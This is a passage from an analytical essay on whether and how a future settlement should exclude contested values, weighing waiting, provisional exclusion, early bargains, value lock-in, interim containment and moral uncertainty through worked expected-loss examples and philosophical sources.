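Open waiting can still be better if the priests are few and peaceful, with only a 5% chance of entrenching themselves, while their neighbours would love to have the land and would probably never give it back. If e is 0.05, s is 0.4, and either kind of waiting itself causes a loss of 5, the expected loss is 37.5 from open waiting and 47 from provisional exclusion. Calling a refusal provisional gives it little advantage over a permanent one if its supporters would be very reluctant to lift it.

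For a group the founders are 99% sure about, provisional exclusion has an expected loss of k + 1.5 + 1.5s. This is slightly lower than the expected loss of permanent exclusion if the review adds little to it, but higher if the review adds more than 1.5. Provisional exclusion also gives the group no chance to entrench itself, so it is a much safer way than open waiting to allow for the remaining 1% of doubt.

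### If reflection can mislead

So far we have assumed that reflection either finds the truth or changes nothing, but it could also persuade people of something false. Suppose it still finds the truth half the time, gives the wrong answer with probability m, and otherwise settles nothing.

A mistaken verdict for exclusion makes no difference, because the exclusion would have stood anyway. A mistaken verdict for inclusion causes a loss of 100 and can happen only when the values deserve exclusion, so it adds 0.8 × m × 100 = 80m to the expected loss. Reflection then has an expected loss of 30 + 80m, before counting delay or entrenchment. If m is 0.1, this is 38, and the limit on e for open waiting drops from 0.6 to about 0.52 when delay adds no loss, and from 0.4 to about 0.29 when it adds 10. If m is above 0.375, the founders would do better to exclude the values permanently than to reflect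 and follow the result.

This is consistent with the rule that a chance to learn never makes things worse. The rule holds for Fisher and Hanemann's planners because they learn the true value of the land. It would also hold for people who knew exactly how unreliable their reflection was. With m at 0.375, a verdict for inclusion would be wrong three times out of four, so the founders would again be 75% confident that the values deserve exclusion, the level at which they are indifferent. If they knew the reflection was any less reliable, they would ignore a verdict for inclusion and lose only what they lost by waiting.

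The main danger of waiting is that people will trust the results of bad reflection too much. Wei Dai worries that people misjudge their own philosophical ability, which would make this more likely. A founder who shares this worry should be less willing to wait, or should at least want an independent check on the result before anyone acts on it.

### How much does delay cost?

The loss from delay, d, depends on what the founders postpone. If all of humanity stays near Earth while it thinks, the rest of the universe goes unused. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that advanced technology could support a very large population living happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay means that lives worth living don't happen. He thinks this loss is extremely large on plausible assumptions, but he advises utilitarians to put safety before speed,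 by maximising the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe at all.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although his title refers to the loss from delay. Founders who defer a decision accept the loss from a later start in return for a better chance of avoiding a flawed settlement.

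Toby Ord thinks humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. He and Bostrom can both be right, because even a tiny fraction of an enormous future is an enormous number of lives. The gains from deciding well also grow with the size of the future, so they should be compared with the losses from waiting as fractions of that future.

A rough calculation shows how this affects d. Suppose that a million years of delay loses 1% of everything humanity could reach, at a steady rate. This rate is invented, but it is in the spirit of Ord's remark. Suppose also that wrongful exclusion loses 300 by wasting the whole value of the disputed 1%, so the entire future is worth 30,000. Delaying everything for a century then loses 0.03, and delaying it for 10,000 years loses 3. The loss reaches 30, the most that waiting can be worth in the main example, after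 100,000 years. If only the disputed 1% waits while everyone else goes ahead, each loss is a hundredth as large.

On these assumptions, waiting a few centuries loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale, and founders would be mistaken to cite that loss as a reason to decide today. But the calculation leaves out the people who are alive at the time. A group whose members will all die before the review loses everything it hoped to see, and a 10,000-year wait would be a great loss to founders who care mainly about their own grandchildren.

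Delay can also cause sudden losses. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes losing benefits gradually from missing a window of opportunity. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects of a choice would fade without further effort and whether people could reverse them if they tried. An exclusion that needs paid guards to enforce it is more reversible in this sense than one that lasts by itself.

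### Will later deciders use what they learn?

Learning the truth is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose reflection leads to the truth 50% of the time, but the people in charge act on it in only 60% of those cases. The chance of a correction is then 30%, and the expected loss is 42, compared with 30 if they always acted on it, before counting any other losses.

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have debated this problem over human extinction. Some people doubt that the future will be good on balance, and so doubt that preventing extinction is good. One reply is that humanity should keep going for now and learn more, because it could end itself later but could not come back from extinction.

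*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that people are least likely to have the option to stop when they need it most, because those living in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If they had both, their world would probably not be so terrible. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, takes the same side.

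This matters for open waiting, because so far the chance of entrenchment has been the same for good and bad values. Suppose instead that only values that deserve exclusion entrench themselves, perhaps because their holders are more willing to use force. If the overall probability of entrenchment is still e, the expected loss from waiting is d + 30 + 100e. Waiting then beats permanent exclusion only if e is below 0.3 when delay causes no loss, or below 0.2 when delay causes a loss of 10, which is half the earlier limit in each case.

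The objection is weaker against provisional exclusion. To lift an exclusion, people only have to hand over some resources, which is far easier than agreeing to end civilisation. A society that has wrongly refused land to some priests may otherwise be decent, with honest courts and a free press, so it could plausibly admit the mistake. That would be much harder for a society that has wrongly accepted servitude and come under the masters' control.

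But the reviewers may be the same people who benefit from the exclusion. If they would lose their homes by finding in the group's favour, a promise to review the exclusion offers little protection. The founders need to estimate how likely the exclusion is to become irreversible in the cases where it was wrong, because if it was right, it doesn't matter whether the reviewers would have been willing to lift it.

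### Bargains that need uncertainty

Waiting can also destroy opportunities that exist only while people don't know how things will turn out. Fin Moorhouse argues this in Forethought's essay on early agreements, by analogy with insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Once it has struck, no policy would benefit both. Moorhouse thinks three kinds of deal about the long-term future are like this.

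The first kind is about who gets the larger share, as in Forethought's example of two great powers racing for 10,000 units of resources. At even odds, racing is worth only 100 units to each power, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, only 6,016 are left, and at 99% only 879. So if both powers expect news that will make one of them a 90% favourite, they can expect to lose more than a third of the gains from a deal once it arrives.

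Moorhouse shows that this holds more generally. If the powers share the same estimate of the odds, they can't expect the odds to move in any particular direction, and a swing away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal swing towards them increases it. The expected surplus therefore shrinks over time, even if one side is already ahead. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can compensate it for dealing now and still benefit.

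The second kind is about how much there will be to divide. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two futures are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob dislikes risk. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she agrees to give him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's original gamble was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and his new one is worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

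The third kind is about what moral inquiry will conclude. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the total amount of wellbeing is what makes a future good, in which case resources can do a hundred times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all of his if the total view is right, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected impact, by her own measure, nearly doubles from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben gains slightly too.

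The servitude group could make a bargain like Ava's. Some of its members might lose interest in servitude if a fair reflection convinced them that it was wrong. They could agree to give up any share if that happened, in return for more than one per cent if the reflection vindicated them. Their opponents might accept, because they think vindication is very unlikely and would mind servitude much less if it were vindicated. After the verdict, the winning side would have no reason to offer anything, so the parties would agree on conditional terms early and leave the moral question for later.

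Uncertainty can help with rules of review too. Moorhouse compares early deals to choices behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose how society is arranged without knowing their own place in it. People who don't know whether later generations will find their values abhorrent have a reason to want generous rights of appeal for everyone. The servitude group has probably missed this chance, since everybody already knows it is unpopular.

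Moorhouse argues, in part, that voluntary deals benefit the parties by their own standards and hurt nobody else. But inherited servitude would hurt the children born into it. His argument therefore supports early deals about dividing resources much better than it supports early permission for one group to rule over others.

Moorhouse also worries that people will sign away their future before they are wise enough, as children might if the law let them. He suggests capping how much anyone can commit and testing whether the parties understand what they are agreeing to. He admits that agreeing on a standard would be hard, since people already disagree about how much understanding to require for euthanasia or organ donation. Courts can already release people from contracts made by mistake or under duress, and he would allow wider grounds for cancelling early deals. Judges would then have to separate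 bad judgment from bad luck, because somebody always regrets a bet afterwards. He concludes that society should begin by allowing a few of the most promising deals.

A reader of the version in Forethought's newsletter objects that powerful parties often break their promises once they no longer need the other side. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not, and suggests that great powers could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches before they became decisive, or jointly build an enforcer. This would do little for a group with one per cent of the resources, which could hardly punish anyone. A promise to review its exclusion would need the backing of someone stronger.

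In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's forum summary of the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests leaving much more to the future. If people can trust later judges to cancel a foolish deal, perhaps they can trust them with the whole deal. The parties would write down only general principles of exchange, and wiser people would later work out fair terms. He suspects really wise deals would look quite different from anything in the essay.

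This would avoid fixing details that nobody yet understands, but it would lose some of insurance's appeal. A homeowner wants to know that the insurer will pay for the house, and would pay much less for a promise that someone wise will do something fair. The servitude group might reasonably fear that "fair" will mean whatever its opponents' descendants believe. It would want the deal to specify at least who interprets the principles and what happens to the one per cent until they do.

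Rivals may nonetheless accept vague terms if each expects to win. Another commenter, OscarD, suggests that the United States and China could agree on a process of moral reflection because each presumably believes that it would lead to its own system. In the servitude dispute scored earlier, the compromise was worth 4 to the group and 7 to its opponents, and outright victory was worth 10 to either side. If the group thinks it has a 60% chance of persuading a fair reviewer, a review is worth 6 to it. If its opponents put that chance at 5%, the same review is worth 9.5 to them. Both prefer the review to the compromise, although they can't both be right about the odds. The overconfident side will discover its mistake just when it has to give something up, so a third party should hold the one per cent before the review begins.

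## What can harmful values do while the decision waits?

The case for waiting depended heavily on e, the probability that a group entrenches itself before the reflection ends. So far e has been an assumption, but its real size depends on what the group can do in the meantime, and a group can raise it without breaking any promises. For example, the servitude group has agreed to respect everyone else's share, but that agreement doesn't cover unowned galaxies.

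In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that what people do now can have lasting effects even if it doesn't cause extinction. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, but not that anyone will choose to do so.

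### Resources that nobody owns

The simplest way for people with harmful values to gain lasting power is to claim star systems before others do. MacAskill thinks star systems may turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever holds them at the start can keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would then favour the groups that happened to be strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. People might trade some systems later, but the initial distribution would still largely determine who ends up with what.

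Even a small group might be able to send spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to all of them at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. A group with one per cent of that output would need a hundred times as long, which is still only days or weeks. So limiting the group's share to one per cent today does little to limit what it can hold later, unless somebody also controls what leaves the solar system.

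Resources within the solar system matter too. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from the same series, points out that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that seized enough of this energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

All this assumes technology far beyond today's. MacAskill thinks it could arrive soon after an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. Someone who thinks that much less likely can worry less about a short wait, but several centuries of reflection would still leave plenty of time for the technology to arrive.

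### Growing faster than everyone else

A group can also gain ground by growing faster than its neighbours. Suppose the servitude group starts with one per cent of all resources and grows at 5 per cent a year, perhaps because the masters invest what others would pay in wages. Everyone else grows at 3 per cent. After t years, the ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1.05/1.03)^t

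The group holds half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239 years. MacAskill once suggested a much longer period, 10,000 years, for a long reflection, and Ord's "centuries (or more)" could easily exceed 239 years too. The group has 6.5 per cent after the first century, 32 per cent after the second, and 99 per cent after about 478 years.

| Group's starting share | Group's growth | Others' growth | Years until the group holds half |
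|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 239 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% | 359 |
| 1% | 3.5% | 3% | 949 |
| 1% | 10% | 3% | 70 |

The difference in growth rates matters much more than the starting share. Cutting the group's starting share to a tenth gives the others only 120 more years, while cutting its growth advantage to half a percentage point gives them about 700.

Nobody can grow at these rates forever. In about 700 years, the others' resources would multiply a billionfold, which is roughly the ratio of the sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the group would overtake the others long before then.

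In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that shares would change so smoothly. He is replying to Paul Christiano's suggestion that in an economy run by machines, each owner might, on average, keep a constant share of the world's wealth. Tomasik expects luck to make some investors rich and others poor, and wars to destroy some fortunes and spare others. He also expects others to react when one power looks likely to dominate, perhaps by banding together against it or by joining it.

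The servitude group's neighbours would presumably notice its growth before year 239, but they would have to decide when to act, and the group wouldn't reach even 10 per cent until about year 125. If a coalition waited until the group was obviously dangerous, several of its members might by then depend on trade with the group.

### Power, successors and machines

A group that rules everyone else can directly block a later decision to exclude its values. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be unlikely to give up power or reflect carefully on how to use it, because moral progress often comes from having to answer critics, and a dictator can avoid them. Even a decent world government would have no outside rivals to push it to change.

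A regime could also preserve its values by choosing the values of the next generation. Children have never reliably inherited their parents' values. But MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents will probably be able to do the same for biological children. A regime could then do without secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it.

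If the masters design the servants' children to want to serve, they will undermine several safeguards suggested earlier for the servitude group. A right to leave will protect nobody, because nobody will use it. Reviewers who visit after fifty years will meet only contented servants. The group will have produced the evidence the review depends on, so the founders would learn very little from a supervised trial unless they also barred the group from designing its children's preferences.

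The people who exclude a group could use the same technology on themselves. MacAskill worries that people may face social pressure to give themselves an unshakeable hatred of views their community dislikes. Founders who did this to prove how much they hated servitude could never fairly consider a borderline case such as the hereditary priests.

The most durable arrangement would be an institution run by AI. A group would write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give it authority over the machines that do police and military work. The group would keep copies of the AI in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. As the AIs in use learned new things, the group would restart the stored original to check that their goals hadn't changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

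Finnveden and his co-authors review why past governments fell, including foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that such an institution could avoid these causes. They are most confident that it could store its values without error and survive natural disasters, and less sure that its AI systems would keep the same goals while learning. Overall, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. However, they also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Immortality may therefore do little to extend a dictator's rule without loyal AI systems.

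The argument that nobody could overthrow the institution assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A group with one per cent has nothing like that dominance, and would first have to grow or settle somewhere easy to defend.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill explains how a group could start with much less. Suppose a world government forms, and its leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders can also lock in more over time, starting with their own position and later adding particular laws.

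Ten such periods add up to 10,230 years, slightly longer than the reflection MacAskill once imagined. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving all ten is about 35%, and it keeps falling after that. To last indefinitely, they would have to make failure less likely in each successive period.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives some reasons why leaders might manage to lock in their values. They could build stability gradually and learn from experience, without deciding at the start which values to preserve. AI might also speed up wars and technological change so much that leaders would need far more stability just to survive their natural lifetimes. Once they had that, adding more might take little extra effort.

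MacAskill concludes that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to entrench themselves permanently. He thinks the American founders may already have passed it with their liberal values, which have lasted in recognisable form for about 250 years. Their constitution also shielded the slave trade from a federal ban until 1808, which shows that a constitution can give a harmful practice an initial period of protection. It is therefore risky for the parties to a settlement to wait until a group looks capable of ruling forever. They need to ask what the group could secure before the next review, and what it could do with those gains.

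### Would the values stay the same?

Robin Hanson is sceptical of MacAskill's fear that values could be locked in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values, and that software never dies but still decays. He thinks the fear makes sense only if a single AI improves so quickly that it can take over the world, which he has long doubted. A reviewer in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) also finds it contentious to claim, as MacAskill does more broadly, that societies are malleable early in their history and rigid later.

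Tomasik adds that AI could make values less stable. Designers can edit a machine's goals far more easily than evolution can alter a human brain. A future AI might also be more like a society of competing parts than a single mind with one purpose. It may be unable to check that a more intelligent successor shares its goals, and competition may force it to build one anyway. But he allows that stable goals, once achieved, might last, much as a golf ball that rolls into a hole tends to stay there.

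Finnveden and his co-authors accept that they can't rule out every source of drift. They suggest that an institution could consult fresh copies of its original AI on hard questions and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the copies' answers, the institution could forbid its systems to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop doing philosophy altogether.

This remedy should worry anyone who hopes that moral reflection leads people towards the truth. If reflection does, institutions that refuse to reflect will be the best able to keep bad values, while better institutions keep learning and changing. The paper makes a similar point, that if all ambitious moral inquiry ended in the same place, only institutions that avoided some of it could remain different. Entrenchment would then happen mostly among values that deserve exclusion, and in that case the founders could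 tolerate only half as much risk of entrenchment.

The sceptics seem right that nobody can be confident values will last a million years, but the servitude group doesn't need its values to last that long. It only needs to be too strong to dispossess when the review comes. Even if its values have drifted by then, its heirs will still want to keep their land, and their new values may be worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that this century might lock in distributions of resources as well as values. For decisions about which values to exclude, the distribution of resources may be the more urgent problem.

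### Interim containment

Interim containment means limiting what a group may seize or do while the decision waits, without ruling on its values. It is meant to keep e low with fewer drawbacks than an exclusion.

*How to Make the Future Better* proposes several limits on claims beyond Earth, from bans on owning certain quantities of resources to a rule that several countries must approve each claim. A modest version would add a clause to ordinary space laws, allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone expects to make the journey soon. The treaties on Antarctica and the deep seabed are partial precedents for restricting claims.

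Limits can also take effect when a stated event occurs. MacAskill's example is a rule that starts once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. People can agree to such a rule before they know whom it will restrain. He also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if machines could produce a thousand years' worth of argument or growth in ten.

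In the growth example, the founders might cap the share of a group whose claim is in dispute at 2 per cent until the review. The group would reach the cap in about year 37. Suppose that anything above the cap then goes to a trustee, who invests it at 3 per cent, and the group keeps growing as before. By year 239 the group would have 2 per cent, the trust about 7 per cent and everyone else about 91 per cent. The group might well stop saving once it could no longer keep the proceeds, but that would also hold its share down.

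A rule like this burdens harmless groups. The priests might have increased their share by working hard, and they would lose the benefit for two centuries. A general rule that nobody may double their share would still restrain only minorities, even though it sounds fairer, because people who start with 99 per cent cannot double their share.

Alternatively, the trustee could hold the disputed one per cent from the start, but it would have to invest those resources to preserve their share of the total. If everyone else grows at 3 per cent a year, a one per cent share left idle falls to about a twentieth of one per cent in a century. Buying a small piece of everything would help, but Tomasik notes that even index funds fall behind investors who pick the most successful assets, and that some opportunities, such as very young companies, are hard to buy that way. The settlement could instead promise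 the trust one per cent of whatever exists on the day of the review. Somebody would then need the power to collect it from people who had treated it as their own for centuries.

### When may people restrain the intolerant?

Philosophers have discussed the related question of when a society may restrict the intolerant. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, would leave intolerant doctrines alone as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claims a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, if their followers reject argument and answer it with violence. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, thinks an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others refuse to tolerate it, but he would restrict its freedom only when others have good reason to believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

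Neither thinks that a repugnant doctrine is enough to justify restraint. Containment also requires more than that, but it has to start before the group threatens anyone's security. A servitude group with 2 per cent of resources in year 37 is not yet a threat, and by the time it is, the others may no longer be able to restrain it. Rawls expects that living under free institutions will usually make an intolerant sect more tolerant, unless the sect is very strong at the outset or grows too quickly. Two centuries should be long enough to influence many generations of ordinary children, but it may not be if the group designs its children to be immune to persuasion.

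On this view, the founders could limit the group's growth and forbid it to design obedient successors if they had good evidence that the growth or the successors would become dangerous. They could not close the group's newspapers merely because they disliked them. Closing them might also leave nobody to argue the group's side when the decision is reviewed later.

It is harder to decide whose danger counts. The servitude group threatens none of the other founders, so if only their security matters, it may have its society as long as the society stays small. If the liberty of children born into it matters too, the danger begins with the first birth, and limiting the society's size doesn't remove it. The founders would then have to ban servitude itself during the wait. I think most would, and reasonably, but they should admit that they would be acting on a moral judgment about servitude, not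 just preserving the status quo.

### Who restrains the enforcer?

Someone has to enforce these limits, and Hanson's main objection is that any authority strong enough to secure a long reflection, or to limit competition between countries, might impose its own values permanently. He complains that MacAskill overlooks this risk. MacAskill does recognise in *What We Owe the Future* that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". He accepts some central power for this reason, but the paradox doesn't explain how anyone would keep that power under control.

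*AGI and Lock-in* gives Hanson's objection considerable support. It argues that, to last, a dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from building powerful weapons and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. An enforcer of interim containment would need much the same powers. Free speech would not reliably restrain that enforcer, since the paper also argues that an institution served by loyal machines would have little reason to fear what people say.

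We can use the earlier numbers to estimate roughly how much risk from containment is acceptable. Suppose containment cuts the chance that the priests entrench themselves from 0.2 to 0.05. Entrenchment adds 50 to the expected loss from waiting, so containment reduces that loss by 7.5. On the same scale, the whole future is worth 30,000. If an entrenched enforcer would waste half of that, containment is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an enforcer becoming entrenched by less than one in 2,000. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a new world authority was that safe.

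But the priests might not stay at one per cent. If they would end up with half of everything, and the harm grows in proportion, the expected loss from their entrenchment is 4,000 instead of 80. Containment then saves about 600, and the founders could accept an added risk of up to 4 per cent. So a powerful enforcer makes sense only against groups that could otherwise take over much of the future. For a group likely to stay small, the founders would do better to use weaker limits and accept some chance of entrenchment.

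The relevant risk is the risk that containment adds. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that any civilisation that wants to survive will have to control weapons of mass destruction, so some of the dangerous powers may exist anyway. The founders can also divide these powers. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. Rivals of similar strength might not even need an enforcer if they grew at the same pace, for example if each limited the number of power stations it built a year.

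A temporary mandate is another possibility. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. However, his example of escape velocity starts with leaders who are secure for only ten years, so a short mandate offers little protection if the enforcer controls its renewal.

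The enforcer should not hold the trust either. In the growth example, the trust ends up with more than three times as much as the group it was meant to contain. An enforcer who also ran the trust would have a strong reason to keep postponing the review, and quite possibly the means to do so.

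## How should people act while moral inquiry continues?

If the founders ban servitude while they wait, they will be enforcing a moral judgment they have agreed to keep examining. Individuals face the same difficulty, since they have to act before they have worked out how to live. The philosopher René Descartes, for example, had to decide how to behave while he doubted most of what he believed.

### A temporary house

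In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes compares examining his opinions to rebuilding a house. People who pull down their home need somewhere to live until the new one is ready, so he first gave himself a "provisory code of morals".

Descartes resolved to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he grew up in, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. Once he had adopted an opinion, he would act on it firmly, even if it was doubtful. He would try to master himself rather than fortune, by not wanting what he could not get. Finally, he would spend his life cultivating his reason, and he says the other maxims rest on this plan to keep learning.

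If he follows his neighbours' customs, he will refuse the servitude group, because nearly everyone sensible today rejects inherited servitude. Under the same maxim in Aristotle's Athens, he would have accepted slavery. Descartes half admits this problem when he says that there may be people just as sensible in Persia or China, and that he follows his neighbours because he has to live with them. The maxim helps people get along with others while they think, but it gives only weak evidence about what is right.

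He prefers moderate opinions partly because a moderate who is wrong is closer to the truth. Suppose granting the group's request is at 0 on a scale, refusing it is at 10, and the compromise with free children is at 5. Either extreme could be wrong by 10, but the compromise by only 5. If the extremes are equally likely to be right, though, the average error is 5 whichever option he picks. Moderation then reduces the average harm only if an error of 10 is more than twice as bad as an error of 5. It also loses much of its appeal when one extreme is far more likely to be right.

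The maxim about self-mastery can also be misused. Descartes says that someone who accepts it will no more wish to be free when in prison than to have a body as incorruptible as diamond, and the masters would gladly teach this to the servants' children. A person can reasonably adopt this discipline for himself, and the group's members might need it during a long exclusion, but it does not excuse what anyone does to someone else.

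Descartes also avoided promises that would limit his later freedom. He saw nothing on earth that was beyond change, and he hoped his judgment would improve. He therefore thought it would be a grave offence against good sense to commit himself to approving of something even after it had stopped being good, or after he had stopped thinking it was. This counts equally against a permanent exclusion and a permanent grant. A promise to review the exclusion is less of a problem, because it leaves the verdict open. Descartes did accept that the law may hold people to vows and contracts, partly to guard against weak resolve.

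Descartes's rule of firm action applies only to practice, so he could follow it and still examine his opinions. Once he had chosen a doubtful opinion, he would act as if it were certain. He compares himself to travellers lost in a forest, who should walk in as straight a line as they can, even if they chose the direction by chance, because they will at least end up somewhere better than the middle of the forest. They may change direction for a good reason, but not for a slight one. He is certain of his reason for choosing the opinion, which is that people who can't find out what is true should act on what is most probable. He kept examining the opinions themselves, and did so for nine years before he reached any firm conclusions in philosophy.

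The founders have a similar reason not to keep changing course. If they granted the group land, evicted it a generation later and then let it back in, its families might suffer more than if the founders had consistently admitted or excluded them. But lost travellers will be content with almost any way out of the forest, and they mostly endanger themselves. The founders' steady policy could have terrible results for other people, so they need to review it more often than the travellers need to check their direction.

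### Binding now, open to challenge later

Descartes made rules for himself, while the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson consider people who have to make laws for one another. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they argue that free and equal citizens should justify laws with reasons that others can understand and accept. The resulting decisions bind everyone now but stay open to challenge. Gutmann and Thompson want them kept open because people make mistakes, and because those who lose are more likely to accept a decision if they have a chance of reversing it later.

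One of their examples is from Oregon, where in the early 1990s a state commission ranked medical treatments to decide what public insurance for poor people would cover. It relied mainly on cost-benefit calculations, which put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. When legislators saw which treatments poor people would still lose, they found more money, although the budget hadn't been on the agenda of the meetings. A review of an exclusion might likewise reveal an option that neither side had proposed.

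A decision can be open to challenge in this sense and still be irreversible. Gutmann and Thompson count the American decision to invade Iraq as provisional because later debate could influence other choices, even though nobody could undo the invasion. An excluded group would therefore still need the reserve suggested earlier.

Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, also treat their own principles as provisional. The principles are morally provisional because new arguments or evidence may show that they need changing, and politically provisional because citizens and their representatives may revise them through actual debate. People can test one principle while holding the others fixed, so they can keep living by the principles as they revise them. Descartes, by contrast, set his existing opinions aside while he worked out which to accept.

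They let anyone challenge a principle by giving reasons, but they reject, and not just provisionally, the idea that politics is only about power. They also distinguish disputes such as abortion, where they think both sides can justify their views to each other, from disputes such as racial segregation, where people can reasonably reject one side. They say people need not argue about slavery again in every generation, because its rejection has survived challenge before and there is no reason to think it would fail now.

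Inherited servitude looks much more like segregation than like abortion, since the children could reasonably reject it. But the group has a better reply than one might expect. Gutmann and Thompson discuss fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee who wanted their children excused from a public school's reading programme. William Galston defends the parents by pointing out that they would gladly grant others the same accommodation. The servitude group could say this too, because it will respect everyone else's share.

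Gutmann and Thompson agree with Galston that children are not mere creatures of their parents or of the state, but they think the school may require lessons that prepare children for citizenship. They say Galston's argument would be stronger before a school board, which could look for another way to teach the same ideas, than before a court, where a ruling for the parents would give them a right to refuse almost anything. Their reply is even stronger against servitude, because the group's offer is fair to the other founders but gives the servants' children nothing in return for their freedom.

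In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, Gutmann and Thompson ask citizens who can't agree to practise an "economy of moral disagreement", which means justifying a policy in the way that rejects as little as possible of the position they oppose. For example, the state could give homosexual and heterosexual couples the same legal rights without requiring churches to recognise either kind of union. Similarly, the founders could refuse to allow servitude on the ground that the children can't leave, without condemning the group's religion, its love of hierarchy or its belief that service is noble. Adults could still serve a master for as long as they wished.

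This does not require the founders to let the group have half as many servants. *Learning to Live Together* (1998), a commentary on Gutmann and Thompson's work, quotes them as asking people to accommodate their opponents "without compromising their own moral convictions". Gutmann and Thompson have sometimes gone further and suggested funding public abortion subsidies only from the taxes of people who support abortion rights. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and Abortion controversy*, argues against that proposal and several general arguments for moral compromise, including one based on respect. His doubts seem to apply even more strongly to servitude. The founders can respect the group by listening to it and giving honest reasons, and they do not also owe it a compromise on any child's freedom.

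### Weighing rival moral views

Founders who are unsure which moral view is right could instead give each view some weight. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) starts with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

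Someone unsure which moral view is right could follow the one she thinks most likely. MacAskill and his co-authors object that the answer would then depend on how she divides up the views. In their example, Sophie gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a rival view, so she follows utilitarianism. She then notices that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each of them 30%. The rival is now the view she thinks most likely, so she has to do the opposite, although she has learned nothing relevant to her choice.

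They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least when the views' scores are comparable. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If a person gives the views credences p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is

p₁ × C₁(A) + p₂ × C₂(A) + …

where C₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on the first view.

Suppose the founders have to decide about the hereditary priests. They give 80% credence to a view that puts children's freedom first and 20% to a view that lets communities run their own affairs. The scores are the same as the two sides' scores in the earlier servitude dispute. The last three columns show the expected score if a point on the community view matters as much as a point on the freedom view, four times as much, or ten times as much.

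| Option | Freedom view | Community view | Equal stakes | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the request | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Compromise | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

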